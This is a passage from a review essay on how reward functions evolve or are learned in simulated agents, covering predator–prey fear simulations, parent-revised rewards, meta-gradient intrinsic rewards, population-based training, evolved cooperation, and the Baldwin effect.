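Kanagawa and Doya varied the danger by giving predators small, medium or large mouths, with larger mouths able to catch prey over a wider angle. In the revised experiments, prey evolved a more negative weight for predators, a larger weight for company and a smaller weight for food when predators had larger mouths. In the first version, fear was also strongest with the largest mouths. Prey therefore seem to evolve stronger fear when predators are better hunters.

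In one of the six large-mouth runs, the predators died out after about 2 million steps, and Kanagawa and Doya left that run out of the comparison. This is reasonable, since prey without predators are no longer under selection to fear them. But the run contains some of the clearest evidence in the study. Before the predators disappeared, the number of prey and the prey's average weight for seeing predators both fell sharply at the same time, which suggests that predators had eaten many of the prey that liked them. The predators had also evolved strong rewards for eating and for seeing prey, and may have died out because they hunted too well. Excluding such runs limits the results to predators moderate enough for both populations to last.

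A smaller food supply had little effect on fear because, Kanagawa and Doya explain, it made life harder for predators as well as prey. But it made the prey's social weight more negative. Prey in a group compete for food, and when food is scarce this may outweigh the protection the group provides.

### Prey that like pitfalls

As a control, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls to test whether any danger would produce fear, or only one that hunts. An agent that touched a pitfall lost 10 units of energy, as much as it gets from ten items of food. The reward function had a weight for seeing pitfalls instead of the one for seeing predators.

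The weight became positive in all five of the runs that were reported, out of seven in total, so the agents evolved to like the sight of pitfalls. If the sign of the weight were random, five positive results out of five would occur about 3 per cent of the time. If the weight became negative in both of the other runs, the result would be much less impressive, because five or more positive results out of seven would occur by chance 23 per cent of the time.

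Kanagawa and Doya point out that the damage was not lethal. In the first version, they also suggest that food gathers around pitfalls when agents avoid them and leave the food that grows there uneaten, so an agent willing to go near them finds plenty.

Colliding with a pitfall takes 10 units of energy from an agent, which leaves a typical agent close to starvation. Prey need about 10 to 20 units to stay alive, and their risk of death rises steeply below 15. In the first version of the experiment, more than 80 per cent of agents died by crashing into pitfalls. The revised experiment kept an average of about 424 agents alive and usually added one food item every two steps, so each agent could eat at most one item every 850 steps on average. At that rate, an agent would need about 8,500 steps of ordinary feeding to recover from a single collision. Unless the food near pitfalls is very abundant,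 liking pitfalls should be a serious disadvantage.

There is some evidence that the food near the pitfalls was abundant enough. In the first version, agents with higher weights for pitfalls had more offspring, and deaths were concentrated around the pitfalls. But if food gathers there because most agents stay away, an inherited liking for pitfalls should help agents reproduce only while it is uncommon, because as it spreads, more agents go there and eat the surplus. The population should then contain a mixture of agents that like pitfalls and agents that avoid them, as happened with predators. However, collisions may kill agents near the pitfalls fast enough to keep the area sparsely populated even when every agent is attracted to it, so that food keeps accumulating. This would fit both the deaths and the positive weights, though Kanagawa and Doya did not test it by removing the food around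 the pitfalls.

They conclude that active hunting played an important part in the evolution of fear. Another experiment in the first version, in which the predators could not evolve, makes this less certain. Their reward weights stayed close to zero, so they never learned to hunt well, and they caught fewer prey and wasted more energy than evolved predators. Yet more of the prey evolved a fear of them, without first evolving a liking for company. Fear therefore does not require a skilful hunter. Even a clumsy predator differs from a pitfall because it moves, kills at a touch, and doesn't let food accumulate around it for long. Finding out which difference matters would require changing them one at a time, for example by making the pitfalls drift or kill instantly.

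The result shows that danger alone is not enough to make something unpleasant. The agents had a built-in input for pitfalls and could inherit a negative weight on it as easily as a positive one. But selection acted on the whole effect of approaching a pitfall, including access to the food beside it, in a population where other agents competed for the rest of the food.

### Rewards that parents revise

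In these simulations, reward functions change only by random mutation. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) lets parents revise them. Its world contains plants and mobile creatures called Ents, which eat, reproduce in pairs, collect objects and die within about 200 seconds of simulated time. An Ent's reward has seven components: food eaten, offspring, pain, and changes in four "currencies", one of which is coins. A coefficient determines how much each component counts. Six coefficients can change from parent to child, but the one for pain is fixed.

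Besides the coefficients, an Ent inherits from its mother an expectation of how much reward each component should have brought by a given age. When it has a child, it compares the reward it has received from each component with this expectation. If, for example, it expected 6 units of reward from coins by its current age but received 9, its child inherits a slightly higher coefficient for coins and a higher expectation. If it received only 4, the child inherits a lower coefficient and a lower expectation.

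Bailey tested this procedure with coins because they supply no energy and collecting them leaves an Ent less time to eat and reproduce. The Ents began with a reward of 0.3 for each coin. A supply of up to 30 coins every 10 seconds did no harm, but with 50 or more the population always died out, because the Ents spent too much of their lives collecting. Bailey then gradually increased the supply from 10 to levels far above 50, at one of two speeds. In some experiments, the Ents' bodies could also evolve, changing in traits such as size and lifespan.

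| What could change | Populations surviving the slower increase | Populations surviving the faster increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Bodies | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour, through learning | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and bodies | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Behaviour, rewards and bodies | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Learning alone delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, because Ents that learned from a fixed reward for coins kept pursuing them. When mothers could revise the rewards, the coefficient for coins fell to about 0.03 or 0.04. The surviving Ents still picked up nearby coins, but did not give up food or mating for them. When bodies could also evolve and coins increased quickly, the population died out. Bailey suggests that harmful bodily variations destroyed it before the rewards could adjust.

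In another experiment, the coins became "vitamins" that gave energy and made reproduction more likely, or "poisons" that did the opposite. All 12 vitamin populations survived, and the coefficient rose to its maximum of 1. With a weak poison whose supply increased slowly, the coefficient fell to about 0.01 and 9 of 12 populations survived. With a strong poison whose supply increased quickly, none of the 12 populations survived. Bailey attributes this to the faster increase, but the poison was also stronger.

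Finally, Bailey trained Ents in a world without coins and gave them a coefficient of 0.001. When coins appeared, the coefficient stayed near zero. When vitamins appeared instead, it rose to the maximum. An inherited reward can therefore remain unused until something in the world makes it valuable, provided that the reward function already includes a term for it.

The size of a coefficient was still a poor guide to the value of what it rewarded. The coefficients for strong and weak vitamins both reached 1, though strong vitamins gave 20 times as much energy. The coefficient for food fell from 0.3 to 0.13 with strong vitamins and to 0.04 with weak ones, although food had not become worse for the Ents. Under Bailey's procedure, a coefficient falls whenever mothers obtain less of a reward than they expected, even if they obtain something else instead.

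A mother's experience determines the direction of the change in her children, unlike in Darwinian evolution, where mutations arise whether or not they would help and selection preserves the useful ones. This is closer to Lamarck's inheritance of acquired characteristics, or to parents passing on values. Selection still has a role, because Ents with many children influence more of the next generation and those that die childless pass on nothing. In the coins experiment, Ents that happened to collect fewer coins tended to have more offspring, which lowered the population's coefficient. Bailey describes this as a kind of majority vote.

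All the Ents share one neural network, which learns from the rewards of the whole population. An Ent with an unusually high coefficient for coins therefore acts on the same policy as its neighbours, and its reward function can't make it a better or worse forager than they are. Its coefficient affects behaviour only by slightly changing what they all learn. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, by contrast, each agent learns from its own reward, so differences in reward can lead directly to differences in survival. Bailey's experiments show that revised rewards can rescue a population when fixed ones cannot. Bailey did not compare the procedure with coefficients that mutate at random, so the experiments do not show whether ordinary mutation would also have rescued the population.

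### What a reward can respond to

In all these worlds, the researchers decided which events could carry a reward, and selection or the mothers' experience could only adjust the amounts. Pain is an important omission, because a penalty for injury could not evolve in either Kanagawa and Doya's design or Bailey's. Kanagawa and Doya's formula for the pitfall world rewards or penalises the sight of a pitfall but has no term for the injury, so an agent that loses 10 units of energy receives no immediate penalty. Bailey's Ents do receive a penalty for injury, but Bailey set it by hand and kept it fixed as a reference point for the other rewards.

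If Kanagawa and Doya had made the reward depend on the change in an agent's energy, much as Damoulas and colleagues did with their drives, a single positive weight would have replaced several of the separate ones. It would have made food good and effort, poison and collisions bad, each in proportion to its effect on energy. Agents that could sense what poison did to their bodies might therefore never have evolved a liking for it.

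Fear of predators would still have needed its own input. An animal loses almost no energy to a predator until it is caught, and by then it can no longer learn. A reward based on energy can teach an agent to avoid losses it survives, but learning to avoid being eaten requires a reward triggered by an earlier sign, such as the sight of the predator.

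## Rewards learned by gradient and by population training in deep learning

In Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, a child's reward weights differ randomly from its parent's, and a change can be judged only by how the agents that carry it fare. Researchers who know exactly how an agent learns can instead calculate which small change in its reward would have led it to learn something more useful. They have used this method to train reward functions that are neural networks with thousands of weights, rather than a handful. Other researchers still mutate rewards at random, but in populations of agents that learn complicated games.

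### Carrying a derivative back through learning

Let θ be the weights of the agent's policy, which change as it learns, and η the weights of its reward function. In the outer loop, the agent's score in some task, such as points in a game, takes the place of fitness.

The agent first acts for a while, collects internal reward, and adjusts its policy to get more of it:

θ′ = θ + α ∂J_in/∂θ

Here J_in is the total internal reward the agent can expect, and α is the size of the step. The outer loop then adjusts the reward function:

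η′ = η + β (∂J_task/∂θ′)(∂θ′/∂η)

J_task is the adjusted policy's expected total score, and β is another step size. The first factor in brackets is how much the score would change if the adjusted policy were slightly different. The second is how much the adjusted policy would change if the reward were slightly different. We can calculate the second factor because the adjusted policy depends on η through J_in in the first equation. The product of the two factors is the *meta-gradient*, the derivative of later performance with respect to the reward function's weights.

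Suppose a newborn vole must go left or right, and a berry worth 1 unit of fitness lies on the right. Its policy has a single weight θ, and it goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is one half at birth, when θ = 0. The reward function also has a single weight η, the internal reward for going right, which starts at 0. Going left always earns 0. If α and β are both 4, the first equation simplifies to θ′ = η, so the first vole learns nothing because η is 0. The second equation still raises η by 4 × 0.25 × 1 = 1, without anyone having to test whether a reward of 1 is better than 0. The next newborn receives this reward for going right, and after one update it goes right 73 per cent of the time. The reward then rises to about 1.79, and the third newborn reaches 86 per cent.

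In this example, the reward would keep rising even though the berry stays worth 1, because a vole with only one chance to learn always learns more from a larger reward.

Natural selection cannot calculate this derivative. Meta-gradients, like exhaustive search, can therefore help us find rewards that suit a learner, but they don't show whether a population would evolve those rewards.

### Learning the reward and the policy together

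In 2010, Sorg and colleagues used gradients to improve the rewards of agents that plan ahead by a fixed procedure. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the approach to agents that learn. In most of their experiments, the agent learned from the task's score plus an internal reward, which was itself trained only to improve the score.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on 15 Atari games, with 50 million steps of play in each run. The agents with a learned reward beat otherwise identical agents without one in all 15 games, and by more than 10 per cent in nine. They also beat agents that received a small constant reward for staying alive in all but two games. Some of the advantage may come from tuning, because the researchers tried 24 combinations of settings for the learned reward and reported the best results, while the agents without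 it used standard settings.

A second set of experiments is more convincing on this point because it used the same settings for every task. The agents controlled five simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper and a humanoid, and had to learn to move forwards. To make the tasks harder, the experimenters withheld the score and delivered the accumulated total every 20 steps. The learned reward, which arrived at every step, significantly improved performance with four of the bodies and worsened it with the fifth, a four-legged "ant".

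Zheng and colleagues then trained the policy on internal reward alone, using the score only to adjust the reward function. With three of the five bodies, the agent did about as well as when it learned from both. It did worse with the hopper and better with the "half-cheetah". A constant reward for staying alive could not have produced this result, because it would not encourage the agent to move.

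This experiment has an inner and an outer loop, but no new agent inherits the finished reward function. The policy and the reward function both start out random and change together within a single training run. This is closer to an animal whose tastes change with experience than to one born with them. A reward function that develops alongside one policy may also be of little use to another, a weakness that *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* describes in rewards inferred from human preferences.

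### A reward for a whole life

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) returned to the setup of the optimal reward problem, in which each life begins with a random policy and only the reward function passes from one life to the next. A life consists of many *episodes*, or attempts at a task, and the outer loop maximises the total score across them.

The reward function is a recurrent neural network with a memory. At each step, it produces one number from the agent's whole history since birth, including earlier scores. The policy takes in only the current situation, so information from earlier episodes can affect the agent's behaviour only through what the agent has learned. The reward function can influence that learning.

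Computing an exact meta-gradient would require backpropagating through every policy update in an agent's life, and there may be thousands. Zheng and colleagues backpropagated through only five and trained another network to estimate the score the agent would earn in the rest of its life. They updated the reward function 200,000 times, averaging each update over 64 lives run in parallel.

Empty Rooms, the first of four small grid worlds, has one invisible goal cell. The goal stays in the same place throughout a life of 200 episodes but changes position between lives. The learned reward led agents to places they had not visited until they found the goal, and from then on led them straight back to it. Two standard curiosity rewards, one for rarely visited places and one for surprising events, kept encouraging exploration after the goal had been found. This lowered the agents' scores because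 each life has only one goal.

Zheng and colleagues did not write a term for novelty into this reward function, and they conclude that curiosity can emerge when it is useful. The agent performed worse when they restricted the reward function to the current step, because a reward cannot favour unvisited places without some record of which places the agent has visited.

The second world, Random ABC, has three objects whose values are fixed for a life of 50 episodes. A's value is between −1 and 1, B's between −0.5 and 0, and C's between 0 and 0.5. Each episode ends when the agent reaches an object. An agent that always goes to C averages 0.25 per episode. If it tries A and C once each and then keeps choosing the better one, it averages about 0.40 in each later episode. Trying A earns 0.25 less on average than choosing C, so this plan earns more on average than always choosing C in any life of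 four or more episodes.

The learned reward produced nearly this behaviour. In a life where A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1, it encouraged the agent to visit one of them in the first episode, the other in the second, and A from then on. It discouraged visits to B throughout. This depended on the outer loop judging the agent by its whole life. When Zheng and colleagues had it count only the current episode's score, the results were worse. An outer loop of that kind penalises any reward that leads the agent to try A and find it bad, even though the agent benefits from knowing this for the rest of its life.

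In the third world, Key-Box, the objects are boxes, and the agent must pick up a key before it can open any of them. The key is worth nothing, and everything changes position in each episode. Agents that learned from the score alone never learned to open a box. Agents given the learned reward came close to the best exploration strategy, because the reward function captured the need for the key. Like the penalty for thirst in the hungry-thirsty world, the learned reward encourages a step that is necessary in every life but contributes nothing directly to fitness.

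The fourth world gave the clearest case of an internal reward that opposes the score. Object A was worth 1 and object C was worth −1, or the reverse, and the values swapped every 250 episodes in a life of 1,000. A few episodes before each swap, the internal reward for going to the better object turned negative, although that object still gave the higher score. The agent's behaviour became more random, and it recovered faster after the swap than the comparison agents did.

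The reward in those episodes helps the agent over its whole life, because the agent needs time to unlearn a habit and its world always changes at the same age. An observer who saw only those episodes would probably conclude that the reward was faulty. This reward function could depend on age, and it did, whereas Kanagawa and Doya's agents had fixed weights. Its timing would presumably mislead an agent whose world changed on a different schedule.

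### What to do and how to do it

An outer loop could also produce the behaviour directly and leave the reward alone. To test this, Zheng and colleagues trained agents with two other methods, MAML and RL². In MAML, a new agent inherits a policy that needs only a few updates to suit its task. In RL², it inherits a policy that has a memory and adapts to the task during the agent's lifetime.

RL² did better than the learned reward because its agents performed well from the first episodes. They could already move around the grid, whereas agents with a learned reward started by acting at random and had to learn everything. Given enough time, the agents with the learned reward did about as well as those trained by RL², and they did better than those trained by MAML.

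The inherited reward worked better than the inherited policies once the agent's body changed. One test swapped the actions for moving left and right, and those for moving up and down. The inherited policies performed badly, but agents with the inherited reward learned to use the new controls, because the reward depended on what happened in the world, whichever action caused it. The reward also remained useful to agents with four additional diagonal moves, which the inherited policies could not have used.

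Zheng and colleagues describe the difference as one between knowing what to do and knowing how to do it. Knowledge of "what" takes effect slowly because the agent must learn from it, but it remains valid when the "how" changes. Damoulas and colleagues had found the same when they reversed the effects of actions between generations. On this evidence, an inherited reward is worth the extra learning time when bodies or the effects of actions vary from life to life. If they don't vary, inherited behaviour is quicker. Zheng and colleagues state that they did not aim to show that knowledge is better stored in rewards.

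They also trained a reward with one kind of learner and gave it to another, a Q-learner, which again found it useful. This is some evidence against Booth and colleagues' worry that a reward suits only the learner used to find it. The outer loop may have helped by starting each life with a new random policy, so that no reward could depend on one agent's habits. But they tested this transfer only in Random ABC, a room of 25 cells with three objects.

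### Evolved rewards in Capture the Flag

Population methods don't need the meta-gradient, only a way of comparing agents. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents at once to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and players can *tag* opponents to send them home. Each agent acts 4,500 times in a five-minute match. An agent that learns only from whether its team won has to work out from that single result which actions mattered, and agents trained this way learned nothing.

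Each agent had an internal reward for each of 13 events, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or seeing the other team score. The agent learned from these rewards in an inner loop, and an outer loop compared agents by their estimated chance of beating each other. An agent that did badly in a comparison copied the better agent's policy, rewards and learning settings. The outer loop sometimes raised or lowered the copied rewards by 20 per cent.

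In Capture the Flag, the designers decided in advance which events were good and which were bad, and evolution determined only how much each event counted. A change of 20 per cent can make a penalty smaller or larger but cannot turn it into a reward. So no agent could have evolved a liking for being tagged, whereas Kanagawa and Doya's prey did evolve a liking for the sight of predators.

Evolving the rewards considerably improved agents' performance in a capture-the-flag game. Two populations differed only in that one used the game's standard points as its reward and the other evolved its own. Pairs of agents from each population played a version of the game without opponents, which none of them had trained on. The agents with standard points captured 14 flags per match, and those with evolved rewards captured 23. The full agents, which also had a more elaborate memory, captured 37, and in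 the ordinary game they won more often than strong human players.

The agents' reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing team's capture both doubled. At about the same time, the agents began to defend their own base more often. The rewards may have changed because novices need a reward for reaching the flag at all, while experts need one for the finer points of defence. But the opponents came from the same population and were improving too, so defence may have become more important. Jaderberg and colleagues did not separate these explanations, but training new agents with evolving rewards against experts from the start could do so.

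This outer loop is Lamarckian because a copied agent inherits a trained policy along with its rewards. A mediocre reward can therefore spread if it happens to belong to a skilful player. Jaderberg and colleagues let each changed agent learn for 1,000 games before altering it again, to avoid judging new rewards too early.

### Why cooperation needed a shared reward

Teammates in Capture the Flag win or lose together, but Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, studied games in which each player's interests conflict with the group's. Five agents play at a time, and each gains a point for every apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so players who pick everything at once leave less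 for later.

In addition to its own points, each agent received an internal reward from a very small neural network, whose inputs were the points each of the five players had recently gained. Evolution could therefore make other players' success rewarding or punishing to an agent, or make its reward depend on differences between its own success and theirs.

Wang and colleagues varied who played together and how they selected the reward networks:

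| Players in a game | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | None | About 0 points for the group | About 400 |
| Chosen at random | One per agent, selected by that agent's own points | No better | Moderately better |
| Matched by how cooperative they had been | None | No better | No better |
| Matched by how cooperative they had been | One per agent, selected by that agent's own points | Very high | Very high |
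| Chosen at random | One shared by all five, selected by the group's points | Very high | Very high |

The second row shows that agents able to evolve an interest in others do not always do so. Suppose an agent in Cleanup enjoys other players' success and therefore spends time cleaning. It loses 10 apples by doing so, but its cleaning gives every player, including itself, 4 more. The group gains 10 apples, but the cleaner ends up with 6 fewer than if it had not cleaned and 10 fewer than each of the other players. When the outer loop selects by each agent's own points, it removes the cleaner's reward function even though the group would be better off with it.

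Now suppose that all five players have this reward function and clean. Each loses 10 apples and gains 20, so the group is ahead by 50. An outer loop that selects reward networks by the group's total will keep this one. In each game the same network supplies the rewards of all five players, so no player with a different reward can exploit the cleaners. Matching cooperative agents with each other works for a similar reason, since agents that clean then mostly benefit others that clean. But it requires a reliable sign of who is cooperative, which the experimenters supplied by measuring how often agents cleaned or how few apples they took.

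Wang and colleagues still selected the policies by each agent's own points, but they selected the reward networks, which formed a separate population, by the group's score. In every game, five different policies used the same reward network, so a successful network had to work with many different policies.

The evolved rewards differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for an agent to find other players' gains rewarding. In Harvest, the evolved network was more complicated, with two large weights of opposite sign, and Wang and colleagues think this was needed to stop players from taking too many apples. They gave the agents perfect knowledge of each other's points, an advantage animals do not have.

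It is harder to say what the shared network corresponds to in nature, because unrelated animals do not draw a common reward function before they interact. Wang and colleagues compare the network to a cultural norm, which can spread when the groups that follow it do well, and to genetic modules that bacteria pass to one another. They suggest kin selection as a further case to study, since relatives tend to share genes and might therefore share rewards. The experiment establishes that the reward favoured by selection depends on whose fitness the outer loop counts. Agents with the same abilities, in the same world, evolve an interest in others under one selection rule but not under another.

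### Outer loops that find a learning rule

Most agents in these experiments have a learning rule that a person wrote, but some recent outer loops change the rule itself. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes an early attempt to find both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. A much larger attempt, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues' *disco rl* (2025), replaces the formula for updating the agent with a neural network.

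Each agent in this system makes some familiar predictions, such as the value of an action, and some whose meaning nobody has specified. A *meta-network*, shared by all the agents, takes an agent's predictions and rewards as input and determines how the agent's policy and predictions should change. At first the meta-network is random, so the agents learn nothing useful. A large population of agents then learns in many different environments, and meta-gradient updates adjust the meta-network to improve their learning.

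The first rule found in this way, Disco57, came from agents playing 57 Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it outperformed earlier hand-designed rules on those games. It also performed well in other environments with different observations and actions, which suggests that it had not merely adapted to the Atari games. A second rule, Disco103, came from a wider range of environments and was stronger. Oh and colleagues found that some of the unspecified predictions had come to identify large rewards a moderate time ahead, and that others had come to predict how random the agent's behaviour was about to become.

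The reward still comes from the environment, but the outer loop shapes how the agent responds to it. This matters for any argument from evolved rewards to evolved valence, because changing the reward and changing the learning rule can have some of the same effects. If an agent should explore more when young, selection could give it either a reward for novelty or a learning rule that keeps its behaviour more random at that age. When the outer loop can change only the reward, every useful adjustment has to appear there, and the evolved reward may look more important than it would in an animal whose whole way of learning could evolve.

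Researchers also have little basis for preferring one kind of outer loop to another. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that comparisons between the methods have been badly lacking.

### Rewards written by people and by language models

Although outer loops have grown, many internal rewards are still formulas that people write. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* reviews several of them, including curiosity and *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions affect what happens next. An agent that maximises a common version of empowerment seeks situations in which its possible actions lead to many different but predictable results. In the middle of an empty grid, for example, four moves lead to four different cells, so the agent's empowerment over one move is 2 bits. Such an agent may stay in a small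 area where it can always switch between many states, and never explore the rest of the world. No outer loop corrects this, because nothing compares the agent's lifetime with those of agents that have other rewards.

Another approach is to have a language model write the reward function as code. In 2023 Ma and colleagues presented Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 receives the code of a simulated task and a description of the goal, then writes a batch of candidate reward functions. A separate agent learns from each. The system then gives the agents' results to GPT-4, which revises the best candidate. The resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks, most of them in robotics.

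This has the same structure as Niekum and colleagues' genetic programming, except that the changes are not random. The language model was trained on a lot of human writing about tasks and rewards, so its first attempts are usually sensible and its revisions respond to what went wrong.

GPT-4 can draw on what people have already worked out, which makes it better than mutation at designing reward functions but less useful as a model of evolution. If a reward for curiosity appeared in a population that started from random numbers, that would be evidence that curiosity was useful there. If GPT-4 wrote one, it might be repeating an idea from the research literature. The reward would still be tested against others, but the set of rewards being compared would depend on what people have already thought of.

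### How the training of language models differs

Language models are usually trained with an inner loop but without the outer loop that shapes an inherited reward. Developers first train the model to predict text, with no reward in the sense used here. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored by a program that checks them or by a separate *reward model* trained on people's judgements. The developers use these scores to adjust the model's weights so that highly scored answers become more likely. This follows the first of the two update equations, but nothing corresponds to the second. A reward model may also learn, but it learns to agree with people's judgements. Nobody adjusts it by having a series of untrained language models each learn from it for a lifetime and measuring how they turn out.

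Developers change a reward when they dislike the result, for instance if a model has learned to flatter its users. This is a kind of outer loop, but it resembles the trial and error that Booth and colleagues observed among experts more than it resembles selection, because developers make few changes and choose each one expecting it to bring the reward closer to what they want.

How to interpret a gap between the reward and the aim depends on whether an outer loop produced the reward. In Zheng and colleagues' changing world, the outer loop improved the reward function by giving a good object a negative reward. When a reward model gives high scores to flattery, the gap is usually an error. Developers sometimes create a gap on purpose by rewarding an intermediate step, but they have to think of it themselves. Without an outer loop, there is no general reason to expect the gap to compensate for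 a limitation of the learner.

The two kinds of agent may also differ in whether they can register the reward. The agents in Capture the Flag and in Wang and colleagues' games receive their latest reward as an input, so they can respond to it at the next step. A language model normally gets no such input. Its developers calculate the score after it has finished an answer, and the score affects the model only by changing its weights. The scores stop when training ends, whereas a vole keeps tasting berries throughout its life. Training by reward therefore does not by itself give a language model an internal reward that operates during use. The model might still have developed states that play a similar role. Researchers such as Williams look for such states, but they would have to find them inside the network, because the training reward alone does not show whether they exist.

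## When selection does without a separate reward

Selection can improve agents without giving them a reward of their own. It can build the right behaviour into newborns, as it did late in Ackley and Littman's long run, or give them a way of learning that doesn't use reward. In a simulation, the designer can also skip selection and reward agents directly for fitness.

### From learned to innate behaviour

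In 1896 Baldwin proposed that behaviour animals first have to learn can become innate over many generations, even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. *How to Shift Bias* divides this *Baldwin effect* into two parts. Learning speeds up evolution by letting animals with only some of the right genes survive and reproduce. But learning also has disadvantages, so selection may then favour animals that need less of it, until the behaviour is present from birth. Biologists call the second part *genetic assimilation*.

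Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated an extreme case. An animal has 20 possible connections in its brain, which help it only if all 20 are right. Each connection has its own gene, which can be right, wrong, or a switch that the animal sets for itself. The animal learns by trying random switch settings, up to 1,000 times, and keeps the right combination if it finds it, which is impossible if even one gene is wrong.

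Without switches, only one genotype in about a million has any advantage, and an animal with 19 right genes does no better than an animal with none. Evolution alone never solved the problem in Hinton and Nowlan's simulations. With switches, an animal that succeeds on guess number g has a fitness of

1 + 19(1 − g/1,000).

An animal born with all 20 right genes has a fitness of 20, and one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. An animal with ten right genes and ten switches has an average fitness of about 7.9. With five switches and the rest right, the average is 19.4, and with one switch it is 19.96. Selection therefore favours animals with fewer switches, but the advantage of replacing the last few with right genes is tiny, as Hinton and Nowlan noticed.

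In *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, Fontanari and Santos (2017) objected that the original simulation showed only that selection favours learning, because many switches remained when it ended. They ran the model until all 1,000 animals were genetically identical. In about 17 per cent of runs, all the animals ended up with fully innate behaviour, after an average of about 2,000 generations. They estimated the chance of this happening without learning at about one in ten million. In the other runs with learning, every animal ended up with a switch or a wrong gene at one or more positions, and since the model has no mutation, the right gene could not return.

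This outcome was more likely when learning reduced fitness less. Innate behaviour was most likely with a limit of about 256 guesses instead of 1,000, at which each guess reduces fitness more. The limit also determines how many chances an animal gets, so the result does not separate the effect of how much learning reduces fitness from the effect of how difficult it is.

In a footnote, Hinton and Nowlan point out that the animal must be able to recognise the right combination before the Baldwin effect can begin. They add that some innate traits may once have been goals that an animal's ancestors pursued. In their model, the animal registers only success, which is also what raises its fitness, so it learns from a fitness-based reward. It no longer needs that reward once all its genes are right.

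### When innate behaviour is worth having

In *Learning and Evolution*, Nolfi and Floreano list several disadvantages of learning: an animal behaves badly while it learns, may learn the wrong thing, and may injure itself or reproduce later. They describe experiments by Mayley in which learned traits were more likely to become innate when learning had such disadvantages. Whether the traits became innate also depended on how easily mutation could make the same changes to the brain as learning did.

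*Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011) describes a similar pattern in players that learn from their payoffs. When learning carries a penalty, their learning rate rises at first, then falls once they cooperate. Selection can also shorten learning by changing the body. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021), the best agents in the population took less and less time to reach a given fitness as their bodies evolved.

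The other main consideration is how stable the world is. *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* argues that static conditions favour instinct and changing ones favour learning, so evolution does not always favour more learning. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, calculated where the boundary between instinct and learning lies for an agent choosing between two options. One option always yields 0. The other has an average payoff drawn anew for each life from a bell curve centred on −1, so it is usually worse. The agent can discover its value only by trying it.

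Suppose for simplicity that one try reveals the payoff exactly. If payoffs vary widely between lives, with a standard deviation of 2, the risky option is better in 31 per cent of lives, and trying it once is worthwhile for any agent that will make at least 4 choices. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the risky option is better in only 2 per cent of lives, and trying it is worthwhile only for an agent that will make at least 237 choices. An agent that will make fewer choices does best to avoid the option from birth.

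Lange and Sprekeler also let the payoff vary from one try to the next. If it varies so much that the agent cannot estimate the average in time, avoiding the option is again best, even if the option is often the better one. So behaviour may be innate because it suits nearly every life, or because the agent doesn't live long enough to learn anything better. When they trained networks with an outer loop, both learned and innate behaviour appeared. Near the boundary between the two, where learning was still the better strategy in theory, some of 1,000 separately trained networks explored and others never did.

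Even in a changing world, learning may be unnecessary. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), evolution produced network structures that handled a changing version of the acrobot task without any learning during life. But *How intelligence can change the course of evolution* (2017) reports that in a world that changes in cycles, learning can affect which genes evolve, depending on how fast agents learn relative to how fast the world changes.

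An innate reward keeps its advantage over innate behaviour mainly when the way to get something good varies between lives, as when Damoulas and colleagues reversed the effects of actions. Where food is easy to get, as in two of Kanagawa and Doya's worlds, selection may hardly shape the reward.

### Learning that stops using reward

An animal can also keep learning while relying less on reward. Nolfi and Floreano describe a 1994 experiment in which simulated animals evolved to find food on a grid. During their lives, the animals learned only to predict what they would sense after each move, and eating had no effect on this learning. Yet they found more food as they learned, and their populations evolved to eat more than populations without learning. Nolfi and Floreano explain that selection favoured networks that happened to forage better as their predictions improved.

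Harvey suggested instead that the training merely repaired damage from mutations. If so, it should also have helped animals from a population that had evolved without learning. When Nolfi tested this, learning to predict made those animals worse at finding food.

Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Breaching the Bottleneck*, asked how learning without reward could evolve. Everything an agent learns from reward has to come through a single number, a limit they call the reward bottleneck. They propose that reward-driven learning evolves first because it works on many tasks. Mutations then let other information influence what the agent learns, until it no longer needs the reward.

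The agents have to approach a target on a plane. The target starts one unit away in a random direction, and after ten steps the agent receives a reward of 1 minus the remaining distance. The agent sees the target, but its view is rotated. The angle of rotation stays the same for a life of 50 trials and differs between lives, so no fixed response to what the agent sees would work in every life.

The reward measures only how close the agent came to the target, but a single step can reveal the angle by which the agent's view is rotated. For example, if the agent moves east and the target appears to move south, the view must be rotated by a quarter turn, because in an unrotated view the target would have appeared to move west.

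Each agent is a neural network whose connections can change in two ways. The first is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a learning rate that starts at zero and can evolve. The second is *neuromodulation*, in which activity in one part of the network changes connections in another:

Δw = ηβ(ŵ − w)

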